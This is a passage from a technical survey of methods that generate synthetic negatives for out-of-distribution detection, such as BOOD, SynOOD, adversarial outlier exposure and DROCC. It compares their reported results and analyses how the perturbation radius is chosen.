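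The main evaluation of CCAT includes corrupted images, which are test images that keep their original labels after changes such as blur or noise. CCAT's error among accepted corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 8.5%, compared with 12.3% for ordinary training and 16.2% for adversarial training. The evaluation also includes attacked and distal images, but no natural images from other classes, so it is unknown how well CCAT would separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Its negatives are closer to real photographs than noise is, which might help, but they differ from training images by at most 0.03 per pixel. A network could learn to recognise such small changes without learning the shapes and textures that distinguish an unfamiliar object.

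## Pushing image features past the decision boundary and decoding them: BOOD

CCAT's negatives look almost identical to the training images they come from. *BOOD* (boundary-based out-of-distribution data generation; Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to produce negatives with different content. It perturbs a vector that represents the training image, then uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to turn the perturbed vector into a new image.

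### From a training image to a generated negative

The diffusion model is Stable Diffusion, which draws images from a text prompt and represents each word of the prompt by an embedding of 768 numbers. Liao and colleagues first train an encoder that maps each training image to a feature vector close to the embedding of its class name. A simple classifier then assigns any feature to the class whose embedding points in the most similar direction. The negatives come from four steps:

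1. For every training feature z with label y, repeat z ← z + α · sign(∇L(z, y)) with α = 0.015 until the predicted class changes, for at most 100 steps. Count the steps.
2. Keep the 5% of features that needed the fewest steps.
3. Push each of these features across the boundary in the same way and continue for c = 2 more steps.
4. Put the perturbed feature in place of the class name in the prompt "A picture of [class]" and let Stable Diffusion draw the image.

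A feature that changes class on the third step therefore moves five steps in total. Each step has a Euclidean length of 0.015 × √768 = 0.42, which is large if the features still have length 1, as they do in encoder training. On CIFAR-100, the selection keeps 2,500 features, and Stable Diffusion generates 100,000 images from them, or about 40 per feature.

A new classifier then trains on the real and generated images together. Besides the usual cross-entropy, its loss uses the energy of an image x:

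E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Low energy means at least one class fits the image well. For example, class scores of (8, 1, 0) give an energy of −8.0, and scores of (1, 1, 1) give −2.1. A small extra network turns the energy into a probability that the image is ID, and the loss pushes this probability towards 1 for real training images and 0 for generated ones.

### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100

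The closest competitor is DreamOOD, which draws images from the same kind of latent space but picks low-probability points at random instead of following a gradient. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. All values are percentages, and the first column of results uses the energy of an ordinary classifier.

| Training data | OOD images | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, DreamOOD | AUROC, BOOD | FPR95, DreamOOD | FPR95, BOOD |
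|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 70.9 | 87.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 76.0 | 79.9 | 90.8 | 70.9 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 78.4 | 95.2 | 99.3 | 24.3 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | 81.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 78.9 | 88.8 | 98.7 | 46.6 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist | 94.8 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 24.1 | 18.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | Places | 90.8 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 39.9 | 33.3 |
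| ImageNet-100 | SUN | 91.7 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 36.9 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | Textures | 80.5 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 54.0 | 51.9 |

BOOD raises the mean AUROC from DreamOOD's 90.2% to 97.4% on CIFAR-100, but only from 92.0% to 92.4% on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. For textures on ImageNet-100, a nearest-neighbour score on an ordinary classifier's features does much better than BOOD, with an FPR95 of 12.9%. Classification accuracy falls by one point on CIFAR-100 and rises slightly on ImageNet-100.

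Liao and colleagues also tested BOOD on two near-OOD datasets with ImageNet-100. Its AUROC on SSB-hard was 80.8%, compared with 74.8% for DreamOOD, but on NINCO the two methods were nearly equal, at 89.8% and 89.5%.

None of the 13 competing methods trains on real auxiliary outliers. BOOD doesn't need them either, but it uses outside data indirectly, because Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge number of captioned images. BOOD also takes a lot of compute: about six minutes to perturb the features, 7.5 hours to generate the images and 8.5 hours to train the detector.

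### What the selection and the gradient contribute

The ablations on CIFAR-100 vary how the negatives are made. The values are means over the five OOD datasets, in percent.

| Features given to the diffusion model | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary, not perturbed | 7.8 | 99.6 |
| Chosen at random, pushed across the boundary | 89.8 | 44.3 |
| Moved away from the class centre | 91.6 | 40.5 |
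| Perturbed with Gaussian noise | 95.0 | 19.0 |
| Near the boundary, pushed across it (BOOD) | 97.4 | 10.7 |

An AUROC of 7.8% is far worse than guessing. Without a perturbation, Stable Diffusion presumably generates ordinary images of the training classes, and the detector learns to reject them. The result also shows that BOOD does not succeed merely by teaching the detector to recognise diffusion-generated images, because the unperturbed features would then have worked too.

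Gaussian noise achieves about 70% of BOOD's improvement over DreamOOD. Using the adversarial direction instead adds 2.4 points of AUROC, while choosing features near the boundary rather than random ones adds 7.6. Liao and colleagues do not report the size of the noise, so a different size might narrow or widen the gap between noise and the adversarial direction.

### Which meaning of "off-manifold" remains

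In the earlier image methods, a negative is an image plus a pattern of pixel changes that no camera would produce, so it lies off the manifold of realistic images. BOOD's decoder is trained to produce realistic images, so its output should be close to that manifold. A successful BOOD negative stays near the manifold but falls outside the part occupied by the training classes, as a photograph of a zebra does for a classifier of cars and ships.

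The codimension argument therefore no longer explains why a negative is OOD. Almost any pixel perturbation moves an image off a thin surface, but a move along the surface takes it out of the training classes only if it changes what the picture shows. The perturbed feature may well be off the surface formed by the encoder's features (nobody has measured this), but the decoder still turns it into a picture.

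Such negatives cover a region that pixel perturbations miss. For the same reason, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* made on-manifold negatives by decoding points at the edge of each class. Natural OOD images are also realistic pictures with unfamiliar content, so they resemble BOOD's negatives more than CCAT's.

### Ambiguous images or unknown ones?

If BOOD pushes a cat's feature until the classifier classifies it as a dog, the decoded image might show an animal that could be either, or simply a dog. Both are ID images, and a detector should not learn to reject them. Hu and Khan's example of a review with both praise and criticism illustrates the same distinction between ambiguous and OOD inputs. Energy can represent this distinction, since class scores of (8, 8, 0) give an energy of −8.7, about as low as for a clear case. But training on ambiguous images as negatives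 would teach the classifier to give them high energy.

A changed prediction is also weak evidence that the image has changed. Stutz, Hein and Schiele perturbed and decoded latent codes in much the same way, but kept the original labels when training on the decoded images.

Liao and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem, noting that too many steps past the boundary can push a feature into another class's region. Their example images gradually turn into other classes or leave the distribution. The ablation with unperturbed features shows how harmful ID images are as negatives. Since full BOOD detects OOD images well and loses little accuracy, most of its negatives are probably not ordinary class members. But nobody has counted how many of the 100,000 images show a known class, or tested whether the detector rejects ambiguous ID images more often than clear ones.

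The geometry partly answers the objection. The gradient points roughly from the embedding of the original class towards those of its rivals. But BOOD uses only the gradient's signs. If the gradient's coordinates are roughly normally distributed, the sign vector has a cosine of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 with the gradient, so about 36% of each step's squared length is perpendicular to it. A feature can therefore leave the known classes as it crosses the boundary between them, but crossing does not guarantee this.

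Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, turn the objection around and argue that near OOD images tend to lie between known classes. They mix the features of two images from different classes, λh₁ + (1 − λ)h₂, and treat the mixture as OOD. In a well-trained network, the class means are often about equally far from their common centre and equally spread out in direction. If that distance is m and there are C classes, a mixture of two class means lies at a distance from the centre of

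m · √(1 − 2λ(1 − λ) · C/(C − 1))

With ten classes and equal shares, this is 0.67m. An auxiliary output trains the network to keep mixtures closer to the centre than real features. On near-OOD tests, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 92.4%, compared with 91.5% for the next best result reported for a method without outlier data. The equivalent figures were 83.1% and 81.6% for CIFAR-100, and 84.2% and 82.4% for 200 ImageNet classes.

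These figures use a different detection score for each training set. With softmax confidence for both, BootOOD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 falls to 89.2%, below the 90.7% of a nearest-neighbour score. On CIFAR-100, the length of the feature vector, which the method is designed to make informative, gave an AUROC of only 43.1%. The results therefore modestly support the claim that points between classes make good negatives.

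Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VMF-GOS* against using mixed images when some classes are rare. They say these images keep too many features of known classes and overlap with the rare classes, whose boundaries are poorly defined because they have few examples. Whether a point between classes is OOD probably depends on the classes. Few real images lie between a frog and a truck, but an image of a crossbreed may well lie between two breeds of dog.

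### SynOOD: replacing the main object

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid some of this ambiguity with SynOOD, a method that specifies what replaces the main object. A language model that accepts images as input lists what surrounds the object. For a picture of a panda, it might list bamboo, a leaf and a railing. A diffusion model then redraws the picture from these words, replacing the panda with background.

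After each drawing, the method computes an energy-based loss with an ordinary image classifier and uses its gradient to adjust the noise from which the drawing started. It does this three times. Li and colleagues describe the process as gradually shifting the picture away from its original subject. (Minimising the loss as printed would instead lower the energy and make the picture look more familiar to the classifier.)

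The detector builds on NegLabel, which uses CLIP to compare each image with the names of the known classes and with about 11,000 other words. It flags the image if the other words fit too well. SynOOD uses 50,000 generated images to adjust CLIP's image features and about half of the word features. The table gives mean percentages over four OOD datasets for ImageNet with all 1,000 classes.

| Images used to adjust CLIP | AUROC | FPR95 |
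|---|---|---|
| None (NegLabel) | 94.2 | 25.4 |
| Drawn from the other words alone | 95.0 | 21.9 |
| Redrawn from training images with the gradient | 97.0 | 14.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from two of the four datasets: Places, where AUROC rises from 91.6% to 97.4%, and Textures, where it rises from 90.2% to 95.3%. The ablation changes both the starting point of the drawing and the use of a gradient, so it cannot separate their effects. The images near the boundary were meant to improve near OOD detection, but the gain there was small. SynOOD reached 77.6% on near OOD images, above NegLabel's 75.5% but below the 82.2% of a detector trained on all of ImageNet.

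### Adversarial outlier exposure

A different way to avoid relabelling members of known classes is to start from outliers. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, take about 10,000 unrealistic images from a GAN trained only on the ID data and perturb each one so that the classifier finds it more familiar:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇E(x)), with ε = 0.5

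They then train the classifier to give a uniform prediction on x′. As in DROCC, the search targets errors that matter for detection, but starts outside the known classes. Even after large perturbations, the images do not resemble ID images. The table gives the mean AUROC (%) over eight OOD datasets.

| Training data and score | No outliers | Outliers | Outliers with random noise | Outliers with adversarial step |
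|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax confidence | 89.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 86.9 | 93.8 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax confidence | 79.2 | 81.7 | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 81.8 | 84.4 | 91.1 | 93.7 |

In three of the four rows, random noise provides most of the gain over unperturbed outliers, much as it did in BOOD. The adversarial direction adds between 0.2 and 2.6 points. The noise is not an exact control because, by its formula, it is typically about 1.4 times as long as the adversarial step. Also, two of the eight test sets are pure noise.

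Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. Perturbing the ID images as well, to keep their energy low under attack, made the results significantly worse, as did replacing the single step on outliers with the stronger PGD search. Botschen and colleagues did not test collected photographs as starting points, so it is unknown whether the method would improve on outlier exposure with real outliers.

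### Attacks on OOD detectors

An attacker can target the classifier or the detector. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, find that this distinction is missing from much of the literature. An attack on the detector can change an ID image so that the detector rejects it, or change an OOD image so that the detector accepts it.

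Adversarial outlier exposure trains only against attacks that make the detector accept OOD images as in-distribution. Botschen and colleagues tested it with a single gradient step that raises the classifier's confidence on OOD images. Large steps pushed the AUROC of ordinary outlier exposure below 50% on some datasets, while the AUROC of the adversarial version fell more slowly and stayed above 50% at every step size. This is limited evidence of robustness because the test attack closely resembles the training perturbation. CCAT also withstood simple attacks much better than strong ones.

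BOOD and SynOOD were evaluated on natural images, so it is unknown whether their negatives make a detector harder to attack. Natural-looking negatives expose a network to few of the pixel patterns an attacker uses.

A defence from 2026 needs no negatives. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add random noise to each test image many times and compute an existing detection score for each copy, with higher scores for more familiar images. Their method, ROSS, takes the median score M and the scores' typical deviation from it, D. With a threshold T that 95% of ID images exceed, the final score is

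min(T, M) + max(0, M − T) · (1 + λ/D)

Suppose T = 2, M = 3 and λ = 0.1. A stable image with D = 0.05 scores 5, while an unstable one with D = 0.5 scores 3.2. An image with a median below 2 gets no bonus, however stable it is. Instability alone separated CIFAR-10 from six OOD datasets with a mean AUROC of 70.5%, compared with 83.7% for the median.

Stoica and colleagues report AUROCs up to 40 points higher than those of earlier methods under attack, and the method protects both against outliers disguised as in-distribution images and against the reverse. They attribute the robustness partly to the score not using gradients, but this alone does not make the detector safe, because an attacker can still average gradients over many noisy copies of an image. The method works with classifiers that are already trained, but it requires many evaluations for every test image.

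### Synthesis without adversarial steps

Several recent methods place negatives directly in a classifier's feature space, without following a loss gradient or generating images. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) looks for directions in which a class's features hardly vary and treats them as the directions that leave the feature manifold. It places negatives at μ + αv, where μ is the class mean and v is one such direction or an average of several.

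The distance α is chosen so that the negative's Mahalanobis score lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores of real features. This score is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, each divided by the variance in its direction. For a two-dimensional normal distribution with variances of 9 and 0.04, the percentiles are 5.99 and 9.21. Along the narrow direction, α is then between 0.49 and 0.61. Along the wide direction, a point would have to move more than 7 to reach the same range of scores.

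Up to 5% of real features score as high as these negatives, but in high dimensions the two rarely lie in the same regions. With 100 independent directions, the 95th percentile of the score is about 124. A real feature reaches it through small deviations in many directions, while a negative along a single direction has to be √124 ≈ 11 standard deviations from the mean. Karzanov and Detyniecki report outperforming earlier methods on near OOD benchmarks, which they consider more important in practice than far OOD tests.

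Peng and colleagues instead sample from a ring around each class's mean direction, slightly farther out than nearly all of the class's real features. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have very few images, their average AUROC was 77.1%, compared with 75.5% for EAT, which trains on real outliers. Their AUROC was much higher than EAT's on house numbers (98.4% versus 83.1%) but much lower on Places365 (67.9% versus 78.3%). The result depends on ODIN, a detection score that perturbs each test image to raise the classifier's confidence. With the plain energy score, their average was 70.3%, slightly below the 71.5% of an ordinarily trained network.

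In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the backgrounds of the training images as negatives. They train the network to give background regions feature vectors with small norms, reasoning that OOD images often have similar backgrounds. The method needs no generator or outside images.

*Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (2026) criticises most existing methods for relying on indirect signs of an outlier, such as distance in latent space or a classifier's uncertainty. Its method directly controls how unusual the generated images are. It changes how a diffusion model samples, without retraining it, to make low-likelihood images more common by a chosen amount. But an odd photograph of a known class can have a low likelihood too, so a negative made this way may belong to one of the training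 classes.

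## Choosing the radius

Published radii range from 0.001 to 40. Much of this range comes from differences in units, but even after conversion some radii are more than 30 times as large as others. The only general rule, the one for DROCC, often gives different radii from those that Goyal and colleagues used.

### The radii in common units

In d dimensions, a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of δ has a Euclidean length between δ and δ√d. The length is δ√d when every coordinate changes by the full δ. Dividing the length by √d gives the root-mean-square change per coordinate, and dividing that by the typical size of a coordinate makes perturbation sizes comparable across different kinds of data.

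Standardised features have a typical size of 1. Pixels scaled from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.31 on MNIST and 0.25 on CIFAR-10. A vector of length 1 with 768 coordinates has a typical coordinate size of 1/√768 = 0.036. BOOD's features start at length 1, and BERT's word vectors have lengths on the order of 1.

| Method and data | Coordinates | Published radius | Euclidean length | Share of a typical coordinate |
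|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with entropy target, one token | 768 | δ = 0.001 | up to 0.028 | 3% |
| BERT with vacuity target, one token | 768 | δ = 0.01 | up to 0.28 | 28% |
| CCAT, MNIST | 784 | ε = 0.3 | up to 8.4 | 97% |
| CCAT, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | ε = 0.03 | up to 1.7 | 12% |
| BOOD, one step | 768 | α = 0.015 | 0.42 | 42% |
| DROCC, thyroid patients | 6 | r = 2.5 | 2.5 | 102% |
| DROCC, heart recordings | 274 | r = 16 | 16 | 97% |
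| DROCC, brain recordings | 178 | r = 10 | 10 | 75% |
| DROCC, spoken words | 3,136 | r = 16 | 16 | 29% |
| DROCC, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | r = 8 to 40 | 8 to 40 | 14% to 72% |
| DROCC, ImageNet | 150,528 | r = 12 to 40 | 12 to 40 | 3% to 10% |

Goyal and colleagues recommend a radius near √d/2 (50% in the last column) because they take the average distance between random points to be about √d when the features are standardised. But √d is the typical distance from a point to the mean. Two independent points are typically √(2d) apart, because their difference has a variance of 2 in each coordinate.

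Their own settings often depart from the rule. The radii for thyroid patients and heart recordings are about twice as large as it suggests, while those for ImageNet are between a fifth and a sixteenth of the suggested value. On CIFAR-10, the radius is 8 for airplanes and automobiles but 40 for birds. All ten classes have the same number of dimensions, d, so a formula based only on d would give them all the same radius.

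For BERT, the smaller radius changes a word vector of length 1 by at most 3% and the larger one by at most 28%. A perturbed vector can be closer to another word's vector than to the original only if the two words' vectors are less than twice the perturbation's length apart, which is 0.055 for the smaller radius and 0.55 for the larger one. The perturbation would also have to point towards the other word. The smaller radius is therefore small by these standards, while the larger one is a substantial change but should rarely turn one word into another. Neither Kong and colleagues nor Hu and Khan compare their radius with the distances between BERT's word vectors, although anyone with the model can compute them.

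These percentages assume that the perturbation comes before BERT's first normalisation step, which rescales each token's vector. After that step, a vector's length is about √768 ≈ 27.7 if the learned scaling factors are close to 1, so the two radii would be only 0.1% and 1% of its length. Both papers perturb what they call the input embedding, which could mean the vector before or after this step.

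A fixed δ also moves longer texts further in total. At δ = 0.01, the perturbation's maximum Euclidean length is 0.9 for a ten-token question and 3.4 for a 150-token post.

### When the radius is too small

As the radius shrinks towards zero, a training point and its negative become the same input with different targets. Kong and colleagues found that calibration error rose sharply when δ was too small, because the model became underconfident on real text. Hu and Khan also warn that such negatives may reduce confidence on ID inputs. For DROCC, Goyal and colleagues report that a small radius puts the boundary too close to the normal data, which causes overfitting and makes the network hard to train.

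The smallest usable radius depends on how steeply the network's output can change. With 20 classes, 95% confidence in one class means that its score exceeds each of the others by log(0.95 / (0.05/19)) ≈ 5.9, if the others are equal. In a uniform prediction, this gap is zero. For a post of 150 tokens, the typical perturbation has a length of 0.28 at δ = 0.001, so the gap has to shrink by an average of 21 per unit of length. At δ = 0.01, the average is only 2.1.

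A simple calculation gives the worst case. Suppose the network cannot separate the training point from its negative and gives both the same prediction. If the training loss adds λ · KL(U ‖ p) on the negative, the best probability for the correct class is

(1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ)

This follows because the correct class gets a weight of 1 from its label and λ/K from the uniform target, while each other class gets only λ/K. The entropy term of Kong and colleagues has no such formula, but its optimum is easy to find numerically. With 20 classes, the results are:

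| Weight of the negatives, λ | Confidence on real data, KL term | Confidence on real data, entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 39.6% |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 59.8% |
| 0.2 | 84.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.1 | 91.4% | 99.9% |

Kong and colleagues use a weight of 1. Their model is right about 85% of the time on 20 Newsgroups, so a confidence of 40% would be severe underconfidence. The actual effect is smaller because an adversarial direction changes the output enough for the network to partly separate the perturbed point from the original.

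### Loss weight and radius

The calculation also explains why the loss weight and the radius should be tuned together. A lower weight limits the damage to predictions on real data when the radius is small, but matters less at a larger radius, where the network can satisfy both targets. Kong and colleagues note that the effect of their negatives depends on both settings and suggest tuning the weights as well as the radius, although they keep both weights at 1.

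The vacuity term behaves similarly. With two classes, no evidence for the wrong class and total strength S, the classification loss that Hu and Khan use simplifies to 4/(S(S + 1)). If the negative gets the same output, the combined loss is

4/(S(S + 1)) − β · 2/S

For β = 1, the minimum is at S = 2.4, where a real text has a vacuity of 0.83 and looks almost completely unfamiliar. For β = 0.1, the minimum is at S = 38, where the vacuity is only 0.05. Hu and Khan tried both weights, but they updated the model separately for each kind of input, so the combined loss only approximates their training.

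A low weight also has a drawback, because the negatives then have less influence even where the network is confidently wrong. Liao and colleagues got the best BOOD results on CIFAR-100 with a moderate weight of 2.5, and they use 1 on ImageNet-100.

### When the radius is too large

If a negative is far from all the data, the network can reject it with almost any boundary in between. Suppose the normal data lie at 0 on a line and the negatives at r. If the network's score falls evenly from positive at 0 to equally negative at r, the boundary is at r/2. The network then accepts anomalies up to 4 away from the data when r = 8, and up to 20 away when r = 40. On CIFAR-10, Goyal and colleagues observed that a large radius made DROCC's boundary loose, so it accepted more anomalies.

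Easy negatives also stop affecting the network early in training. In DROCC, the correction on a negative is proportional to its predicted probability of being normal. Once that probability has fallen to 1%, the correction is 1% of its maximum, even if the boundary near the data is still inaccurate. Kong et al. and Hu and Khan also report that large perturbations made their negatives ineffective.

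In a synthetic test by Goyal and colleagues, the normal points fill a ball of radius 1 rather than lie on a thin surface. With a very small r, the negatives around most points are also inside the ball, and training does not converge because no boundary separates the two labels. With a suitable r, DROCC reached an AUROC of 99.4% against anomalies at a distance of 1.2 from the centre and 100% at 1.6. Goyal and colleagues attribute the small shortfall at 1.2 to the boundary lying slightly outside the ball.

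A negative perturbed too far can also land in another class, as on the concentric spheres, and is then mislabeled as OOD rather than just easy to detect. Liao and colleagues addressed this risk in BOOD by testing c = 0 to 5 additional steps after the predicted class changed. They got the best results with c = 2 and explain that fewer steps may leave the feature too close to the ID data.

BOOD measures this distance from the decision boundary, so the total distance adapts to each training image. The distance past the boundary depends on both c, the number of further steps, and the step size. The feature crosses the boundary during a step of length 0.42, so with c = 2 it ends between 0.83 and 1.25 beyond the crossing point, measured along its path. Halving the step size would halve that distance for the same c.

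### The radius inside CCAT's target

Stutz and colleagues do not report a sweep of ε for CCAT. They vary the exponent ρ, which has a similar effect because it determines how far a perturbation can go before the true label loses most of its weight. The label's weight falls to one half at

‖δ‖∞ = ε · (1 − 0.5^(1/ρ))

The table gives this distance for ε = 0.03, with the robust error in percent after rejection of low-confidence images.

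| ρ | Change per pixel at half weight | Robust error, SVHN | Robust error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0150 | 43.0 | 72.4 |
| 2 | 0.0088 | 44.2 | 70.6 |
| 4 | 0.0048 | 35.8 | 66.3 |
| 6 | 0.0033 | 32.8 | 69.8 |
| 8 | 0.0025 | 42.3 | 65.3 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 38.5 | 63.0 |
| 12 | 0.0017 | 36.3 | 63.0 |

Standard image files store 256 brightness levels, so neighbouring levels differ by 0.0039 on a 0-to-1 scale. At ρ = 6 and above, a perturbation smaller than one level halves the label's weight in the training target. The error on clean CIFAR-10 images, without rejection, stayed between 9.2% and 10.1% across the sweep. The model therefore classified real images about as accurately even when the target changed over a tiny distance, but its confidence on them became easy to disturb, as later attacks on CCAT showed.

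The errors on SVHN rise and fall by up to ten points between neighbouring settings, so the sweep does not identify a precise optimum there. The attacks also vary in how well they find confident errors, which adds to the uncertainty.

### Why two papers on BERT differ by a factor of ten

Kong and colleagues chose δ = 0.001, while Hu and Khan found δ = 0.01 best in all their experiments. Hu and Khan adopted Kong and colleagues' experimental settings, and both papers use BERT-base, nearly the same perturbation, and 20 Newsgroups as one of their datasets. The tenfold difference despite these similarities suggests that the best radius depends on more than the distance at which text embeddings leave a data manifold.

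The training target is a more likely explanation. To reach a uniform prediction, a two-class softmax classifier with 99% confidence has to close a gap of log 99 ≈ 4.6 between its scores, while an evidential output of (1, 99) has to lose 98 units of evidence to reach zero. If the evidence grows linearly with the output of the network's last layer, the evidential change is about 21 times as large, and a longer step would make it easier to learn. This explanation is untested and depends on how much evidence the network usually assigns.

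The criteria for judging the radius also differed. Kong and colleagues considered calibration as well as OOD detection, while Hu and Khan plotted FPR90, which depends only on how the inputs are ranked. Only Kong and colleagues use the on-manifold term. If both sweeps used powers of ten, each locates the optimum only to within a factor of about three in either direction, and the true gap could be much smaller than a factor of ten.

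Hu and Khan compared their model trained on adversarial negatives alone with the method of Kong and colleagues, which they ran with its default settings, including its smaller radius. The mean AUROC of Kong and colleagues' method was about the same on 20 Newsgroups but 6 points lower on TREC and 8 points lower on SST. The larger radius therefore went with better results on two of the three training sets, but the two models also differ in their output and in the on-manifold term. Training the same model once with each radius, keeping the rest of the loss the same, would show how much the radius matters.

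### On-manifold steps longer than the off-manifold ones

Although Kong and colleagues start from the intuition that on-manifold points need a small radius and off-manifold points a large one, they say the on-manifold radius need not be the smaller of the two. Their results agree. With both terms in the loss, all their measures were stable for on-manifold radii from 0.00001 to 0.01, and the upper end of that range is ten times the radius of the negatives. Accuracy began to fall only above 0.1.

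The ablation without negatives gives exact figures for the on-manifold term alone, all in percent:

| On-manifold radius | Accuracy, 15 newsgroups | Calibration error, 15 newsgroups | NBAUCC, held-out newsgroups | Calibration error, 20 newsgroups | NBAUCC, movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 87.61 | 4.69 | 3.83 | 6.35 | 35.70 |
| 0.0001 | 87.93 | 4.48 | 5.33 | 6.76 | 43.87 |
| 0.001 | 88.29 | 3.52 | 7.39 | 4.43 | 38.00 |
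| 0.01 | 88.73 | 2.77 | 7.94 | 5.00 | 35.80 |

On 15 newsgroups, every measure improves as the radius grows. The largest radius, 0.01, is also the one Hu and Khan use for negatives. At that distance from a newsgroup post, they train BERT to report no evidence for any topic, while the other method trains it to predict mostly the original topic. Both methods improve OOD detection on average.

Both methods can work because they step in different directions, and with 768 dimensions per token, both kinds of points can easily lie at the same distance. A radius that works well for one direction and target may therefore work poorly for another.

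### Which settings come from the reported test sets

Hu and Khan illustrate their choice of radius with the FPR90 on SST against IMDB, one of their reported tests, and say the other tests gave the same result. They therefore chose the radius using the OOD data on which they evaluate it, so the published gains may be somewhat optimistic. They chose the weight of the vacuity term for ID texts using ID validation data.

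Kong and colleagues use the same settings for all six datasets, which limits how closely the settings can fit any one dataset. But they do not explain how they chose these values, and their parameter study measures OOD detection on four of those six datasets. Their data splits include development sets only for ID text.

Goyal and colleagues chose several of DROCC's settings by cross-validation but do not say whether the validation data contained anomalies. Validation on normal data alone cannot show that a boundary is too loose, and it is hard to see how it could have led to a radius of 8 for airplanes and 40 for birds.

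In the main text, Liao and colleagues do not name any separate OOD images for tuning BOOD. They acknowledge that the settings may be hard to tune and suggest finding a way to choose c automatically. Stutz and colleagues set CCAT's rejection threshold on 1,000 clean images that they did not use to measure errors. They kept ρ = 10 on SVHN even though ρ = 6 gave a lower error there.

### A procedure without OOD data

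The following procedure is pieced together from these sources, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It relies on the fact that too small a radius hurts performance on held-out ID data, while too large a radius usually does not. The example uses invented numbers for a classifier with 100 standardised features and ten classes, and candidate radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8.

1. Find the distance from each training point to the nearest training point of another class. Suppose it is at least 9 for 95% of the points. A radius below 4.5 then keeps their negatives closer to their own training point than to any point of another class. This excludes 8.
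2. Fit a flat subspace to the neighbours of each training point, as in the EMNIST measurements. Measure how far held-out real points lie from the subspace around their nearest training point, and suppose that 95% are within 1.5. Then measure the negatives in the same way. If 10% of their squared length is along the subspace, their distance from it is √0.9 = 0.95 times the radius. The radii 0.5 and 1 give distances of 0.47 and 0.95, no larger than those of many real points, so this check excludes them. The radii 2 and 4 give 1.9 and 3.8 and remain.
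3. Train with the remaining radii and several loss weights, and measure accuracy and calibration error on held-out ID data. Reject any setting that loses more than 0.5 points of accuracy or raises the calibration error.
4. Leave one or two classes out of training, retrain with each remaining setting, and measure how well the model detects the missing classes. Repeat this with other classes and choose the setting with the best average AUROC.

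The last two steps might give these results, in percent:

| Radius | Loss weight | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC on left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negatives | – | 92.0 | 5.0 | 76 |
| 2 | 1 | 90.3 | 11.2 | rejected |
| 2 | 0.3 | 91.8 | 4.1 | 81 |
| 4 | 1 | 91.9 | 4.4 | 78 |

The procedure selects a radius of 2 with a weight of 0.3. It would have rejected this radius without the lower weight. For a method that uses the ℓ∞ norm, the equivalent is δ = 2/√100 = 0.2 if every coordinate changes by the full amount. With the random start of Kong and colleagues, the typical length of the perturbation is 82% of the maximum, so δ would need to be about 0.245.

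One-class detection has no classes to leave out. The simplest substitute for leaving one out is to choose the smallest radius that passes the other checks, because a larger radius leaves more room for a loose boundary. The distance to other classes is also unavailable, but a user can count how many negatives lie within r of a training point other than the one they were generated from. DROCC's simplified search does not check this.

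For text, measuring the distance from a subspace makes more sense in a later layer, because any perturbed input embedding differs from every real text. The user would record how far each δ moves the features in that layer and compare this with the distances of held-out texts from the subspace. The network changes during training, so the user would need to repeat these measurements on the final model.

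Left-out classes test near OOD detection, and the best radius for far OOD inputs may be different, as it was for the on-manifold radius of Kong and colleagues. A user who expects mainly far OOD inputs should therefore give the left-out classes less weight when choosing the radius. The classes used for tuning also cannot be used for the final test.
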